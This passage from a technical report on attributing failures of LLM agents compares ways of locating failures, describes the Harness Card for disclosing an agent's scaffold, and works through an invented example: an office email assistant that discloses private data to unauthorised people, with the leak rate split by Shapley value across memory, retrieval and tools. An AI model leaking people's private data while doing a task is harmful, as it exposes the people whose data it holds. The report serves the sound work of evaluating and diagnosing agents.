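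Some of the classifier's success may be legitimate, because the agent may have stated its mistake plainly enough to spot from a single step. Xu and Gao could not tell how much of the success came from such statements and how much from traces left by inserting the mistakes. Their results on AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural failures, also show that a score on one kind of failure does not necessarily carry over to the other.

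| Failures | Word classifier, one step at a time | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The two methods tie only because the set mixes inserted and natural failures. The kind of task may explain part of the difference, since every programming failure in the set was inserted and most of the natural failures came from agents using tools.

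The causes of natural failures are also harder to isolate. Who&When Pro inserts one error into a run that would otherwise have succeeded, while many real agents fail on tasks they were unlikely to solve anyway. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. In another collection, 81.1% of the transcripts contained more than one labelled error. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, even though only one error was inserted.

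A good score on inserted errors is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because it shows only that a method can recover the kind of cause that the testers planted. The most useful faults for the letting office to plant would be ones it has already seen, such as an old lease or an outdated email address. The prompt instructions in Who&When Pro make the base model err, so they can't test whether a method recognises a failure of memory or retrieval.

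### Recording the configuration

A reader can't interpret an attribution without knowing which agent the engineers tested. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a Harness Card that describes the scaffold in seven layers. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the models within one scaffold differed by 2.5 to 5.0. The differences between models were small partly because the researchers had chosen models with nearly equal leaderboard scores.

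The last column gives invented settings for the office assistant.

| Layer | What the card discloses | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computing environment, file and network access, time and step limits | Test copy of the office's systems; 30 steps |
| Tools | List of tools, their descriptions and error messages | Calendar, contacts and email, with a dummy mail server |
| Context | Length limit, compaction, retrieval method, persistent memory | Five best-matching documents; saved copy of the notes; no compaction |
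| Scheduling | Loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation | One agent; stops after replying; one retry after a tool error |
| Observability | Logs and checkpoints | All messages, tool calls and results |
| Verification | Checks on the output | Valid email address; no check of the content |
| Governance | Permissions, secrets, human approval | May write to any contact without approval |

The card puts memory and retrieval in the same layer, so the engineers have to describe them separately if they attribute failures to each. It has no entry for the base model, so they must also add the model's version and settings. The last two rows show that nobody checks the content of a message or approves it. Because this was true in all eight settings, comparing their failure rates could not show whether the missing check caused any leaks.

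### The letting office's report

With the card attached, the rest of the report can be short.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant discloses private data to someone with no right to it, in a reply or through a tool. All leaks count equally. |
| Scoring | Clerks labelled every run without knowing its setting. |
| Tasks | 1,000 emails, each run once in all eight settings. The engineers restored the notes and the calendar before every run. |
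| Memory off | The assistant has no stored notes. |
| Retrieval off | The assistant cannot search the company's documents. |
| Tools off | The assistant can only reply to the sender. |
| Kept the same | Base model, instructions and loop |
| Failure rates | None 2%, M 4%, R 3%, T 3%, MR 6%, MT 14%, RT 5%, MRT 20% |
| Rule for shares | Shapley value over memory, retrieval and tools, which splits joint effects equally |
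| Not attributed | The 2% that remains with all three off |

The results follow in percentage points, with 95% margins that treat the runs as independent.

| | Leave-one-out effect | Separate effect or interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 ± 2.8 | 2 ± 1.5 | 8 ± 1.2 |
| Retrieval | 6 ± 3.3 | 1 ± 1.4 | 3 ± 1.3 |
| Tools | 14 ± 2.9 | 1 ± 1.4 | 7 ± 1.2 |
| Memory and retrieval | | 1 ± 2.3 | |
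| Memory and tools | | 9 ± 2.8 | |
| Retrieval and tools | | 1 ± 2.2 | |
| All three | | 3 ± 4.4 | |
| Not attributed | | 2 ± 0.9 | 2 ± 0.9 |
| **Total** | Not a division of the risk | **20** | **20** |

The leave-one-out effect for memory predicts that removing memory alone would mean 15 fewer leaks per 100 emails. To predict the effect of removing two parts, the engineers have to use the failure rates. Without memory and tools, the assistant leaks on 3% of emails, a drop of 17 percentage points. Adding the two leave-one-out effects would give a drop of 29 points, and adding the two Shapley values would give 15.

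The interaction between memory and tools is the largest and the only one clearly above zero. To investigate this joint fault, the engineers could examine the leaks in which a stored note reached a third party, then use new runs to test a repair at that point, such as requiring a clerk's approval.

Suppose the leaks cost the company £20,000 and different teams maintain memory, retrieval and tools. If every leak costs the same, then under the Shapley values the memory team would pay £8,000, the retrieval team £3,000 and the tools team £7,000, leaving £2,000 for whoever maintains the rest. The teams should agree on the rule before they see the figures, because £4,500 of the memory team's bill comes from splitting the cost of the interaction between memory and tools equally between those two teams.

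### Questions for a reviewer

Most errors in an attribution leave a sign that a reviewer can find without rerunning the agent.

| Question | Sign of an error |
|---|---|
| Which outputs can count as failures? | The rate covers only final replies, or only runs that used a tool. |
| What replaced each component? | The report calls a component "off" without describing what the agent had instead. |
| Could the agent still finish its tasks? | Scores fall to nearly zero, or many runs never end, whenever one component is missing. |
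| How much do repeated runs differ? | The effect is no larger than the gap between two runs of the unchanged agent, or has no interval. |
| Did the testers count changes in both directions? | The report lists failures that occur only with the component and none that occur only without it. |
| Did they test combinations? | They call a component harmless because removing it alone changed nothing. |
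| How did they divide joint effects? | The shares sum exactly to the total, but the report names no rule. |
| Which other model did they compare? | The report gives the base model's share without naming a reference model. |
| Could the method have named a different kind of cause? | It attributes every failure to the agent's decisions. |
| Did a restored run match the original? | The testers compared restored copies only with one another. |
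| Does the method work on natural failures? | All the test errors were inserted, or the report gives no score for a simple rule such as always choosing the last step. |
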